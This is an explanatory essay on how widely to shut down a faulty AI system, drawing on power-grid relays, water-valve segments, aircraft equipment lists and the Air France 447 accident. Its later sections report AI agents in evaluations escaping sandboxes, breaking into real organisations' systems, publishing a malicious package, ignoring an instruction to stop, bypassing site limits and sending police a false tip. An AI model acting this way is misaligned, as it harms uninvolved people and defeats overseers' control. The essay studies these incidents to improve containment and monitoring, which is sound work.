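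A differential relay doesn't respond to faults in neighbouring zones, so it can't provide backup protection for them. Grids often add a separate timer as backup. If current still flows shortly after a breaker should have opened, the timer trips the surrounding breakers.

There can be gaps between the monitors in an AI system too. Suppose one monitor checks that a hospital's guideline assistant finds relevant passages, and another checks that each answer agrees with the text the language model received. If the software in between cuts the passages short, perhaps dropping a warning about kidney disease, neither monitor detects a problem. The hospital can close this gap by having the second monitor compare the answer with the passages as the search returned them, so that both monitors cover the handover from the search to the model.

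#### Where time grading stops working

An AI operator could also stagger its switches so that more of the system shuts down the longer a fault lasts. If the X-ray tool stops returning collapsed-lung results, software could switch off that finding after one minute, all ten lung findings after three and the whole tool after five. The intervals would have to allow time for each switch-off to reach every workstation and for checking whether the errors have stopped.

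For crashes, a gap of a few minutes before the next switch may be enough. For a doubled error rate, the gap would have to be more than a week, because the hospital's monitor for one group of findings takes 8.3 days to collect enough checks. Few people would want to wait that long with a possibly dangerous fault. Automatic widening is therefore best for faults that cause error messages, while a person has to decide whether to widen for other faults on weaker evidence.

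Time grading also needs a clear order from source to customer. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* describes it as best suited to radial networks, where power flows outward along branches. If two parallel lines feed the same place, a fault on one can draw current backwards through the other. Schneider Electric warns that with ordinary relays, such a fault disconnects both lines whatever the settings. Adding relays that react to current in only one direction solves this problem.

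An agent that writes notes to its memory and later reads them has a similar loop. A bad answer may come from a bad note, which may have come from an earlier bad answer. If both the note and the answer look wrong, the operator can't tell from that alone which caused the other. A record of when the agent wrote each note, and what sources it used, would help.

### Water networks: units made of valves

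A crew has to close the valves around a burst water main before repairing it. The crew can shut off the broken pipe alone only if there is a valve at each end, so a map that treats each pipe as a separate unit can be misleading. The engineer Thomas Walski therefore proposed a different map in *Water distribution valve topology for reliability analysis* (Walski, 1993). Its basic unit is the *segment*, the smallest part of the network that valves can isolate. In this map, segments are the points and valves are the links between them.

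A segment is effectively a unit of fallback. Software engineers could draw the same kind of map, with units as points and switches as links, instead of the usual component diagram.

#### N valves or N − 1

At a pipe junction, a utility can put a valve on every pipe or on all but one. Leaving one out saves money, but the pipe without a valve belongs to the same segment as the junction. If that pipe bursts, the crew has to close the valves on all the other pipes at the junction. A pipe between two four-way junctions takes two closures to isolate if it has a valve at each end, and six if it has none.

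The number of closures matters because valves rust, fill with debris or disappear under new asphalt. If each valve works with probability r and failures are independent, the chance that all k valves around a segment close is r^k:

| Valves to close | 99% of valves work | 90% work | 70% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 81% | 49% |
| 3 | 97% | 73% | 34% |
| 4 | 96% | 66% | 24% |
| 6 | 94% | 53% | 12% |

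Jun (2005), in *Strategic valve locations in a water distribution system*, mentions a rule of thumb that no segment should need more than four valves. If 90% of valves work, about one in three closures of a four-valve segment does not go as planned. Mottahedin, Giudicianni and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis, design, and maintenance of isolation valves in water distribution networks*, surveyed water companies in four countries and collected failure rates ranging from 1% to 30%, so all the table's columns are realistic.

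A valve that sticks open merges the segments on either side of it, so the crew has to close valves further away. In Jun's small example network, a pipe failure cuts off an average of 75 customers if 90% of the valves work, 121 if 70% work and 198 if only half do. The map of pipes and valves is the same in all three cases, but the units that the crew can isolate get larger as more valves fail.

The extra valve at a junction acts as a spare. If each valve at a four-way junction works 90% of the time and all four pipes have one, the shutdown from a burst stays on that pipe's side of the junction 97% of the time. With only three valves, it stays there 90% of the time if the burst pipe has a valve and 73% if it doesn't. Averaged over the four pipes, the fourth valve cuts the chance that the shutdown spreads from 14% to 3%. Jun still thinks that N − 1 valves, one fewer than the number of pipes,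 may be the better choice when more than 90% of valves work, because each valve costs money to install and maintain. When fewer than 60% work, Jun recommends a valve on every pipe.

Isolating some AI units also takes several steps. To stop an agent's payments, an operator may have to revoke its login, cancel its scheduled payments, empty the queue of waiting tasks and stop a second agent that uses the same account. If each step works 90% of the time, all four work 66% of the time, just as with the valves. A single control at the payment system that refuses everything from the account would replace all four steps. Before dividing a system into smaller units, an operator should count how many separate actions it will take to isolate each one.

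#### When failures are not independent

In 2005 an Iranian water company found that eight valves it needed to isolate a broken pipe did not work. Staff then tried to close the valve on the main tank, but it was also faulty, so they had to drain the tank before they could repair the pipe. Mottahedin and colleagues report that up to 70% of the company's valves had at times been broken or paved over. If valves fail independently at that rate, the chance of nine failures in a row is 4%, compared with one in a billion at a 10% failure rate.

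Valves in the same street are often the same age, and one road crew can pave over several in a day, so failures can cluster. When they do, all four valves around a segment may work more often than the table indicates. But if one fails, the next valve out is more likely to have failed too, so the wider backup is less reliable than it looks. The same is true of AI switches that all depend on one login page.

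Regular use is the main protection. Two of the Italian companies in the survey slowly open and close their valves on a schedule, which prevents rust and helps staff remember where the valves are. The Iranian company has since reduced its share of broken valves to below 20% through a decade of maintenance and renewal.

#### Areas that lose water by accident

Closing a segment can also cut off places outside it. If the only route from the reservoir to a neighbourhood runs through the closed segment, the neighbourhood loses its water although its own pipes are intact. Engineers call this *unintended isolation*. Walski's *How Many Isolation Valves are Enough?* gives the example of a pumping station that three pipes appear to supply. One pipe lacks a valve at its end, so a break in that pipe shuts down a segment that all the station's water passes through.

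Shutting off part of a water network can also lower the pressure in areas that are still connected, because the water has fewer routes to take. Similarly, switching off an AI component can send its fallback more work than it can handle. If the X-ray tool is off, radiologists may fall behind on other scans that never involved the tool.

A utility can find unintended isolation by closing each segment in a computer model and counting the customers who lose water. An AI operator could do the same with its list of components and their users, though the list may miss teams that use a model's output without telling anyone. Occasional short, planned shutdowns are a good way to find these teams, provided someone watches for complaints.

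Walski also estimated that valves should be about 80 metres apart, by weighing their cost against the value of the water that customers would go without. Walski advises treating this figure with caution because it rests on many assumptions, but it is close to the median spacing of 83 metres at 13 utilities. No comparable figure exists for AI systems, and there probably can't be one until operators publish what their switches cost and how often they use them.

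### Aircraft dispatch: a list of what may be broken

An airliner can fly safely with some equipment out of order, such as a landing light on a daytime flight. The *minimum equipment list* (MEL) names the items that may be inoperative at takeoff. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *ED Decision 2020/012/R* (2020) defines an item as a component, instrument, piece of equipment, system or function, so the list can include both large and small units.

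The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains the rules for minimum equipment lists (MELs), which identify equipment that may be inoperative during flight. Anything that affects airworthiness and is not on the list must work. Each airline writes its own list from a master list for the aircraft type. The airline's list may be stricter than the master list but never more lenient, and the FAA must approve it.

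An entry in an aircraft's minimum equipment list states how many of an item the aircraft has, how many must work, and under what conditions it may fly without the rest. Some entries require a mechanic to do something first, such as locking a valve shut. Others require the crew or the flight planners to change how they operate. In one FAA example, equipment that measures the distance to a radio beacon may be out of service if the flight stays below 24,000 feet.

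Each item also has a deadline for repair, which does not count the day someone discovers the fault:

| Category | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A | Whatever the item's entry specifies |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

An airline may extend a category B or C deadline once on its own authority, by no more than the original interval, and should notify the FAA within 24 hours. Further extensions need the FAA's approval. NATA (2024), an American aviation trade association, calls the list "not a 'free pass'". Mechanics have to deactivate the item and label it, and the label serves the same purpose as printing "not checked" on an X-ray report.

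#### Why the deadlines matter

Temporary fallbacks accumulate without deadlines. Suppose each of the X-ray tool's 40 findings needs switching off once a year on average, at random times. Two or more findings are off at the same time on about 4% of days if repairs take three days, and on 30% of days if repairs take ten. If repairs take 120 days, about 13 findings are off on a typical day. Faster repairs keep the system closer to tested settings, even if the number of switches stays the same.

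A list for the hospital's X-ray department might begin like this:

| Item | May be off for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed-lung finding | 10 days | Reports print "not checked", and a radiologist looks for collapsed lungs |
| Software that puts urgent X-rays first | 10 days | Radiologists read X-rays in order of arrival |
| Broken-rib finding | 120 days | Reports print "not checked" |
| Record of which model version produced each result | Not at all | None |

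Switching off either of the components in the first two rows is acceptable, but switching off both is not. With both off, nothing moves a patient with a collapsed lung up the queue, and it could be hours before a radiologist opens the X-ray. The hospital could add a condition, like those in airlines' lists, that the sorting software may be off only while the collapsed-lung finding works.

But no list can cover every combination of faults. The FAA therefore expects staff to consider how several faults affect each other, and what would happen if something else failed during the flight. Anyone asking to add an item to the master list has to name the next most critical failure. NATA adds that when an aircraft meets every condition on the list, the operator still has to decide whether it is safe to fly.

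Airlines can make this judgement because every flight has a takeoff, and the list applies only until then. If something fails in the air, the crew follows the flight manual instead. An AI service that runs day and night has no natural point for this check, so its operator has to set one. At the start of each day, a named person at the hospital could review everything that is switched off and decide whether the tool may keep running. This review would cover only faults that someone has already noticed.

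### Aircraft control: a few modes for many failures

The Airbus A330 handles failures during flight in a different way. Its pilots steer with a sidestick that sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A *control law* is the set of rules by which the computers translate the stick's movements. France's accident investigators, the BEA, describe the main laws in the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012):

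| Law | What the stick controls | Protection against dangerous flying |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | How the aircraft turns and climbs | Full, including against stalling |
| Alternate | Climbing as in normal law; in one version, rolling is more direct | Reduced, with a stall warning in place of stall protection |
| Direct | The position of the control surfaces | None, apart from warnings such as the one for a stall |

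Another law applies in extreme attitudes, such as when the aircraft has rolled by more than 125 degrees. Because many different failures lead to one of these few laws, pilots can learn how the aircraft handles under each, rather than learning a separate technique for every combination of broken sensors and computers. Meta's named levels for switching off functions serve a similar purpose.

The A330 has three measurements of airspeed and normally uses the middle one. If one differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and use the average of the remaining pair, and the pilots keep normal law. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both and change to alternate law. They do the same if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots within a second. The aircraft thus stops using a single sensor first and switches to a coarser fallback only when the computers cannot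 tell which sensor is reliable.

*Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst, 2023) describes a car that responds to failures while driving by shutting down less important functions and giving their computing capacity to critical ones. The paper contrasts this with planning for each failure separately, where the number of plans doubles with each computer in the car and the designer has to redo them all whenever someone adds an application. In one simulated scenario, the paper's method cut the extra capacity needed for backups by 80%. However, the car may switch off a working function because something else has failed, and its state is harder to predict.

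#### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. At 2:10:05 its airspeed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure speed. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft changed to alternate law. Two copilots were at the controls because the captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier. When he returned, a minute and a half after the readings became wrong, the aircraft was already in a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. It fell into the Atlantic at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

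The BEA lists the change of control law, together with the wrong speeds, as the first in a succession of events that led to the accident. The copilots then made control inputs that destabilised the flight path. They did not connect the missing speeds with the right procedure, were late to notice and correct the deviation, did not recognise the approaching stall, and never diagnosed the stall itself. Flying's *The Final Chapter* concludes that almost all of these events related to the crew's training and expectations. But the BEA's 41 recommendations also cover cockpit design, flight simulators and aircraft certification, which suggests that it did not think better pilots would be enough.

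The change of law made the copilots' task much harder. In normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if a pilot holds the stick all the way back, but in alternate law that movement can cause one. At cruising altitude, the wings are typically only about 1.5 degrees from the angle that triggers the stall warning, which leaves little room for error. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. They did not recover from the stall, even though the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

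The stall warning stops if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the computers then treat the readings of the wing's angle as invalid. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms when there is too little airflow for a reliable measurement. But measured speeds can also be that low when an aircraft is deep in a stall, so the warning can stop while the aircraft is still stalled. A monitor for an AI system should distinguish "no fault found" from "no valid data".

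The automation also returns one part at a time. Once two speed readings agree again, the display automatically resumes showing the lines that suggest how to steer, but a pilot has to switch the autopilot back on. Blocked probes usually clear within a minute or two, so a crew may have to follow several such changes while still working out what went wrong.

An AI tool's fallback mode can require a similar adjustment from its users. Suppose a prescribing tool normally refuses any dose above the safe maximum, but in fallback mode only displays a warning. A doctor who is used to the refusal may assume that any dose the tool accepts is safe. The screen should therefore state what the tool no longer prevents, because a doctor who sees only a label such as "limited mode" would not know to check the maximum. Doctors also need to practise in that mode, preferably on invented patients. If the hospital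 can't arrange this, having the tool refuse all prescriptions and returning to paper may be safer than using a mode that looks almost normal.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The hospital could combine several of these practices in its X-ray tool. If switching off the collapsed-lung finding has no effect, staff would switch off all ten lung findings and, if that also fails, the whole tool. If each switch works 90% of the time and they fail independently, at least one of the three works 99.9% of the time. To make independence more likely, the widest switch should work without the tool's own software, for example by disconnecting the tool from the hospital network. Anything staff switch off would have a repair deadline, and the screen would show which of a few modes the tool is in.

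These practices fit neural networks less well. Closing valves keeps the damage in one segment of a water network because water can't get past them. A shared neural network has no such internal boundaries, so when the hospital hides the collapsed-lung result, the fault behind it may still affect the other 39 findings.

AI faults can also give no obvious sign, as with the mismatched search index. But a short circuit produces a current that a relay can detect within a fraction of a second, and a burst main usually floods a street. The wide backup trip in a power grid works well because the relays can detect that the fault is still there. If nobody can tell whether an AI fault is still present, nothing triggers the wider switch.

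A partial remedy is to compare several sources and react when they disagree, as the A330 does with its three speed measurements. This worked on Air France 447 because the ice did not affect all the probes in the same way at the same time. Had all three shown the same wrong speed, taking the middle value would not have revealed the problem. Comparing three copies of one AI model has this weakness, because they have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. It is more useful to compare a model with a differently trained model, a fixed rule or a person, though even these can make the same mistake, for example if they all rely on the same mislabelled X-ray.

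## Deciding how wide to cut during an incident

Staff often have to act before they know how far a fault reaches. Suppose the vendor updated the X-ray tool last night, and this morning the tool missed two obvious collapsed lungs. The update may have damaged only that finding or all 40. Staff can switch off the collapsed-lung finding (a narrow cut) or the whole tool (a wide cut). They have to choose now, but finding out which cut is right could take days.

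### When the wide cut is better

Both cuts stop the collapsed-lung finding, so the choice depends on the other 39. Let

- q be the probability that the fault reaches beyond the narrow unit,
- H be the daily harm if it does and the other findings keep running,
- V be the daily value lost by also stopping the other findings if they are healthy.

The narrow cut is a mistake only if the fault reaches further, so its expected cost is qH a day. The wide cut is a mistake only if the other findings are healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − q)V a day. The wide cut is better when

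qH > (1 − q)V, or q > V / (V + H).

Suppose V is 10 and H is 90, both measured in the same unit, such as dollars. The threshold is then 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%.

| q | Expected daily cost of the narrow cut | Expected daily cost of the wide cut | Better cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | 9.8 | Narrow |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | Equal |
| 30% | 27 | 7 | Wide |

Only the ratio of H to V matters, so rough estimates are often enough. Here the harm is nine times the value. If staff can't agree whether it is four or 19 times, the threshold lies between 5% and 20%. If they think q is 30%, they should make the wide cut either way.

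The best way to estimate q is to check which components the findings share. All 40 findings come from one network, and the update replaced all of it, so 30% is a reasonable guess. If the problem had started after someone adjusted a setting that applies only to collapsed lungs, q might be 2%, and the narrow cut would be better.

Staff can also apply the rule one step at a time. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the fault reaches beyond collapsed lungs but only a 4% chance that it reaches beyond the ten lung findings. If the ratio of harm to value is the same for every finding, they should switch off all ten lung findings and leave the other 30 running.

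### Harm from the fallback, switching costs and new evidence

The rule assumes that the fallback does no harm, but radiologists may fall behind on other scans when the whole tool is off. If this delay causes extra harm F a day, whether or not the other findings are healthy, the threshold for the wide cut rises to (V + F) / (V + H). With F = 20, the threshold is 30%. If F is at least as large as H, the wide cut is never better.

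Switching also has one-off costs, such as calling in extra radiologists. A cost of 40 adds 20 a day to a two-day shutdown, which raises the threshold from 10% to 30%. Over 20 days, the same cost adds 2 a day and raises the threshold to 12%.

The rule also uses a fixed q, although every checked X-ray changes it. Suppose staff make the wide cut at q = 30% but keep the tool running with its results hidden. They spend the day's 400 checks on the other 39 findings. They would expect eight errors at the normal error rate of 2%, or 16 if the update has doubled that rate.

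Suppose staff find eight errors and 392 correct answers. Each error is twice as likely if the error rate has doubled than if it hasn't, and each correct answer is 0.98 times as likely, so the whole result is only 0.08 times as likely. The odds that the fault reaches further fall from 0.43 (30% against 70%) to 0.034. This lowers q to about 3%, and staff can turn the other findings back on. If 16 of the 400 answers had been errors, q would have risen to 91%.

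One day of checks can therefore be enough to detect a fault that affects most findings, but a fault in only two or three other findings would take much longer to detect. If the wide switch also stops the tool from computing, there are no new answers to check, and staff can learn only from stored X-rays. A switch that hides the results is therefore more useful than one that shuts down the server, as long as running the tool does no harm by itself.

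### Wide first or narrow first

Because q changes, the operator is choosing a sequence of cuts. The operator can cut wide and restore each part once there is evidence that it is healthy, or cut narrow and widen the cut if a preset trigger fires.

Cutting wide first costs V a day until the healthy parts are back, and cutting narrow first costs H a day until the trigger fires. If restoring takes R days and the trigger takes W days, wide first is better when

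q > V × R / (V × R + H × W).

With V and H as before, the threshold depends heavily on these two times:

| If the fault reaches the other findings | Days to restore (R) | Days until the trigger fires (W) | Threshold for wide first |
|---|---|---|---|
| They crash, and an alarm reports it | 2.1 | 0.1 | 70% |
| Their error rate doubles without any error message | 2.1 | 8.3 | 3% |
| The same, but restoring needs a month of approvals | 30 | 8.3 | 29% |

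At 400 checks a day, it takes 2.1 days to tell whether the error rate has doubled. With the monitor for one group, it takes 8.3 days.

Starting with a narrow cut suits faults that are easy to see, like the short circuits that set off wider backup trips in power grids. If a fault causes no error message, it is usually better to start with a wide cut, because the trigger for widening a narrow one may take more than a week to fire.

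Starting with a wide cut can lead staff to restore the tool too early or too late. Users press staff to restore it, so staff may accept weak evidence that it is safe. If nobody is responsible for restoring it, healthy parts can stay off for weeks. Slow restoration also makes people reluctant to use the wide switch next time.

Starting with a narrow cut often goes wrong because staff trust their first diagnosis. If they think the AI is failing on collapsed lungs, they may check only collapsed-lung cases, which can't reveal a fault anywhere else. Each wider cut also comes only after a narrower one has failed, as when Waymo went from restricting flood-prone roads to pausing service in whole cities.

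### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

Anthropic used both sequences in 2026. AI developers test how well their models can hack, usually in environments that should have no internet connection. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of such an environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The same day, it found records in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations.

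By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, all connected with one outside partner's test environment. Pausing only the tests with that partner would have been enough, but nobody knew this on 23 July. The wide cut delayed some tests, but another break-in could have harmed a company that had nothing to do with the tests.

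Anthropic then restarted the work in pieces, each with its own condition. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what had changed by the end of August:

- Internal cybersecurity evaluations resumed after a short pause, with a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment and with stronger isolation for high-risk tests.
- Evaluations by outside partners resumed under new rules, such as checking before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.
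- Most training in higher-risk environments resumed after several weeks. Some environments were still waiting for a manual review, and others for a newer classifier.

In July Anthropic had drawn the boundary by type of test, but Claude's unwanted behaviour also occurred outside cybersecurity. On 28 September the company discovered that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been making up tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic's first response was narrow. It told the police that it had ended the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

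On 9 October Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The earlier restriction had covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. The suspension will last until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour.

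The evidence by then suggested a high q. Anthropic described most of the cases as *persistence*, in which Claude can't finish a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Several models had done this in different kinds of work, so any evaluation with internet access might have produced another case. One model exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, and another submitted a real form after being told to stop before the last step.

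V was also fairly low, because Anthropic could run some tests offline and drop others. It could no longer make some comparisons with other companies' models, since standard tests of web search use the live internet. Anthropic bore most of this loss itself, whereas customers bore the loss when it disabled two models for all users in June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes widespread frustration among those customers.

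A wider cut on 23 July would not have prevented the false tip, which Haiku had sent five days earlier, but a wider review might have found it sooner. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days after Haiku sent it and told the police nine days after that, a delay the department called "unacceptable". An operator can investigate much more widely than it cuts, because reading old records doesn't take anything out of use. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic has since widened its review to also cover internal use of agents and training.

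Even the October cut did not cover every place where the behaviour had occurred. The suspension applies only to evaluations, but in one case Claude Mythos 5 got into a state agency's database without paying the usual fee while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for ordinary work. For most internal work with agents, Anthropic relies on tools that detect and block such actions. Cutting off internet access there would be much more disruptive, so limiting the suspension to evaluations is defensible, but only if the blocking works.

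### Meta's removal of one Muse Image function

Meta launched Muse Image, an image-generation model, on 7 July 2026 as part of its Meta AI chatbot. One function let users tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person in an AI-generated image. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), the people in these images received no notice, and anyone who objected had to opt out. Privacy campaigners protested, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out.

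Meta removed the tagging function on 10 July, three days after the launch (Straight Arrow News, *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*). In a statement quoted by Tubefilter (2026), Meta described tagging as "one way" to generate images and said that it had "missed the mark". The model stayed in use, and PPC Land reports that Meta was preparing it for advertisers.

The narrow cut was easier to justify here than in Anthropic's case. People objected to what the function was designed to do, so Meta did not need to search for a hidden cause. Meta could also remove that function without affecting the rest of Muse Image. Stopping all of Muse Image would have taken away many images that nobody had complained about.

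But q was not zero. Muse Image accepts photos as input, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, so someone could presumably still save a stranger's picture from Instagram and upload it. Removing the tag only made using a stranger's picture less convenient. Meta did not disclose how many images people had already made with the tag.

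Meta could have made an even narrower cut by allowing tags only for people who had agreed to them. This would have answered the main objection and kept the function for willing users, but Meta would have had to build a way to ask for consent. Removing the function stopped new tags at once, and Meta could still bring tagging back with consent later.

### What to settle before an incident

If staff have to work out who may do what during an incident, the fault keeps running while they discuss it. The hospital could settle most of this in a short table:

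| Cut | Who may make it | Trigger | If nobody has shown that the rest is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finding | Any radiologist on duty | One serious miss, or an alarm from the finding's monitor | Switch off the group after four days |
| Group of ten | Any radiologist on duty | Faults in two findings of the group | Switch off the whole tool after four days |
| Whole tool | Any radiologist on duty | Faults in two groups, or a serious fault right after an update | Already off, with a review every day |

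#### Who may stop the tool

Any radiologist who notices a fault should be able to switch off the whole tool first and explain afterwards, because waiting for a manager can lead to a greater expected loss than a shutdown. At q = 30%, the expected loss is about 1.1 per hour of waiting and about 0.3 per hour of shutdown. Restoring the tool can wait for a second person's approval. Easy access also makes it easier to switch the tool off by mistake or as an attack, so each use of the switch should alert the people responsible for the tool.

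The plan should also specify which decisions belong to the vendor. A hospital may be able to hide a finding itself but need the vendor to restore last month's model, and the vendor's staff may be off duty when the hospital needs them.

#### Automatic or manual

The threshold rule also helps decide whether software should make a cut without asking anyone. If q is the probability that an alarm is right, an automatic cut is worthwhile when q is above V / (V + H), where V is the value lost to a false alarm and H is the harm that the cut would prevent. Ending one test run loses almost no value, so software can do it even if most alarms are false. Alarms should be much more reliable before software can switch off an entire hospital tool on its own.

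Anthropic's new classifier is at the least disruptive end of this scale. It blocks the suspicious action before it takes effect, ends that one task and alerts a person, who can then consider a wider cut. OpenAI's new monitoring lets people act first. According to Fortune (2026), it should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and it pauses the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

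Thirty minutes is a quick response for a person, but an agent can do a lot in that time. In one of the July incidents, Claude published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. A pause after 30 minutes might have come too late for several of those systems. Irreversible actions need an automatic block before they happen.

#### Time limits on partial operation

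A narrow cut leaves the rest of the tool running without proof that it works. The hospital can limit the expected harm by setting a deadline for checking the other findings. If q is 5%, the expected harm is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 a day. If the hospital accepts a total of 20, it has about four days to finish the check.

The consequence of missing the deadline is just as important. If a narrow cut simply expired, a faulty finding would come back into use because nobody had looked at it. In both the hospital's table and OpenAI's rule, missing the deadline leads to a wider cut. This encourages staff to investigate, since they lose more of the tool if they do nothing. The deadlines in aircraft equipment lists are instead meant to get known faults repaired.

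#### Evidence before restoring

Parts return to service sooner on average if staff check them one at a time rather than all at once. Suppose the hospital has switched off the whole tool and needs 832 checks on each of the four groups to rule out a doubled error rate. If staff divide their 400 daily checks equally, all four groups return after 8.3 days. If they finish one group before starting the next, the groups return after 2.1, 4.2, 6.2 and 8.3 days. The average wait falls to 5.2 days, and the last group returns no later than before. Staff should start with the group for which losing the tool does the most damage.

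The evidence should also include cases that nobody used to design the repair. Anthropic tested its new blocking measures on the incidents it had reported, and they blocked every one. Passing that test is necessary but not sufficient, because engineers who know the old cases can easily build something that catches only those. Anthropic's condition for restoring internet access is stricter, because the measures must reliably catch behaviour like the reported cases. A published limit on how many new cases the measures may miss would make the condition stricter still.

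People can also approve a part that is not ready. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that runs them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, removed those, and returned them to training only after they had been repaired and given a new certificate. Yet Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. A simple way to do this would be to require a written reason and a second reviewer.

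### What the rules require

Two articles of the EU's AI Act directly concern stopping a high-risk AI system. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider (normally the company that developed the system) to design it so that the people overseeing it can, where appropriate and proportionate, decide not to use it in a particular situation and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

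Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the organisations that distribute and use it. If the system also poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

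In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Item MANAGE 2.4 calls for ways to replace, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and for organisations to assign responsibility for doing so and make sure that people understand it. NIST's accompanying playbook also suggests thresholds for deactivation, criteria for returning parts to service, and procedures for deactivating either systems or their components.

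On 9 October 2026, the Trump administration announced that AI companies must notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

| Rule | What an operator or provider can stop or correct | How fine the unit must be |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | One output, use in one situation, or the system | Not specified |
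| AI Act, Article 20 | The system | Not specified |
| NIST, MANAGE 2.4 | The system, or its components in the playbook | Not specified |

None of these rules requires a provider to build a separate switch for each function. Article 14 covers a single output and the whole system but nothing in between, so a hospital could meet it with one stop button and the freedom to ignore any result. Article 20 seems to allow a narrow cut, since removing a faulty function may be enough to correct a system. The provider would then need evidence that the rest of the system meets the requirements, which is hard to obtain quickly when the extent of the fault is unknown.

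The AI Act gives providers a reason to plan partial shutdowns in advance. A later change to a high-risk system can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment before the system may continue in use. The definition excludes changes that the provider foresaw and planned in the original assessment. A vendor that describes and tests the reduced modes of an X-ray tool in that assessment should be able to use them in an incident without a new assessment.
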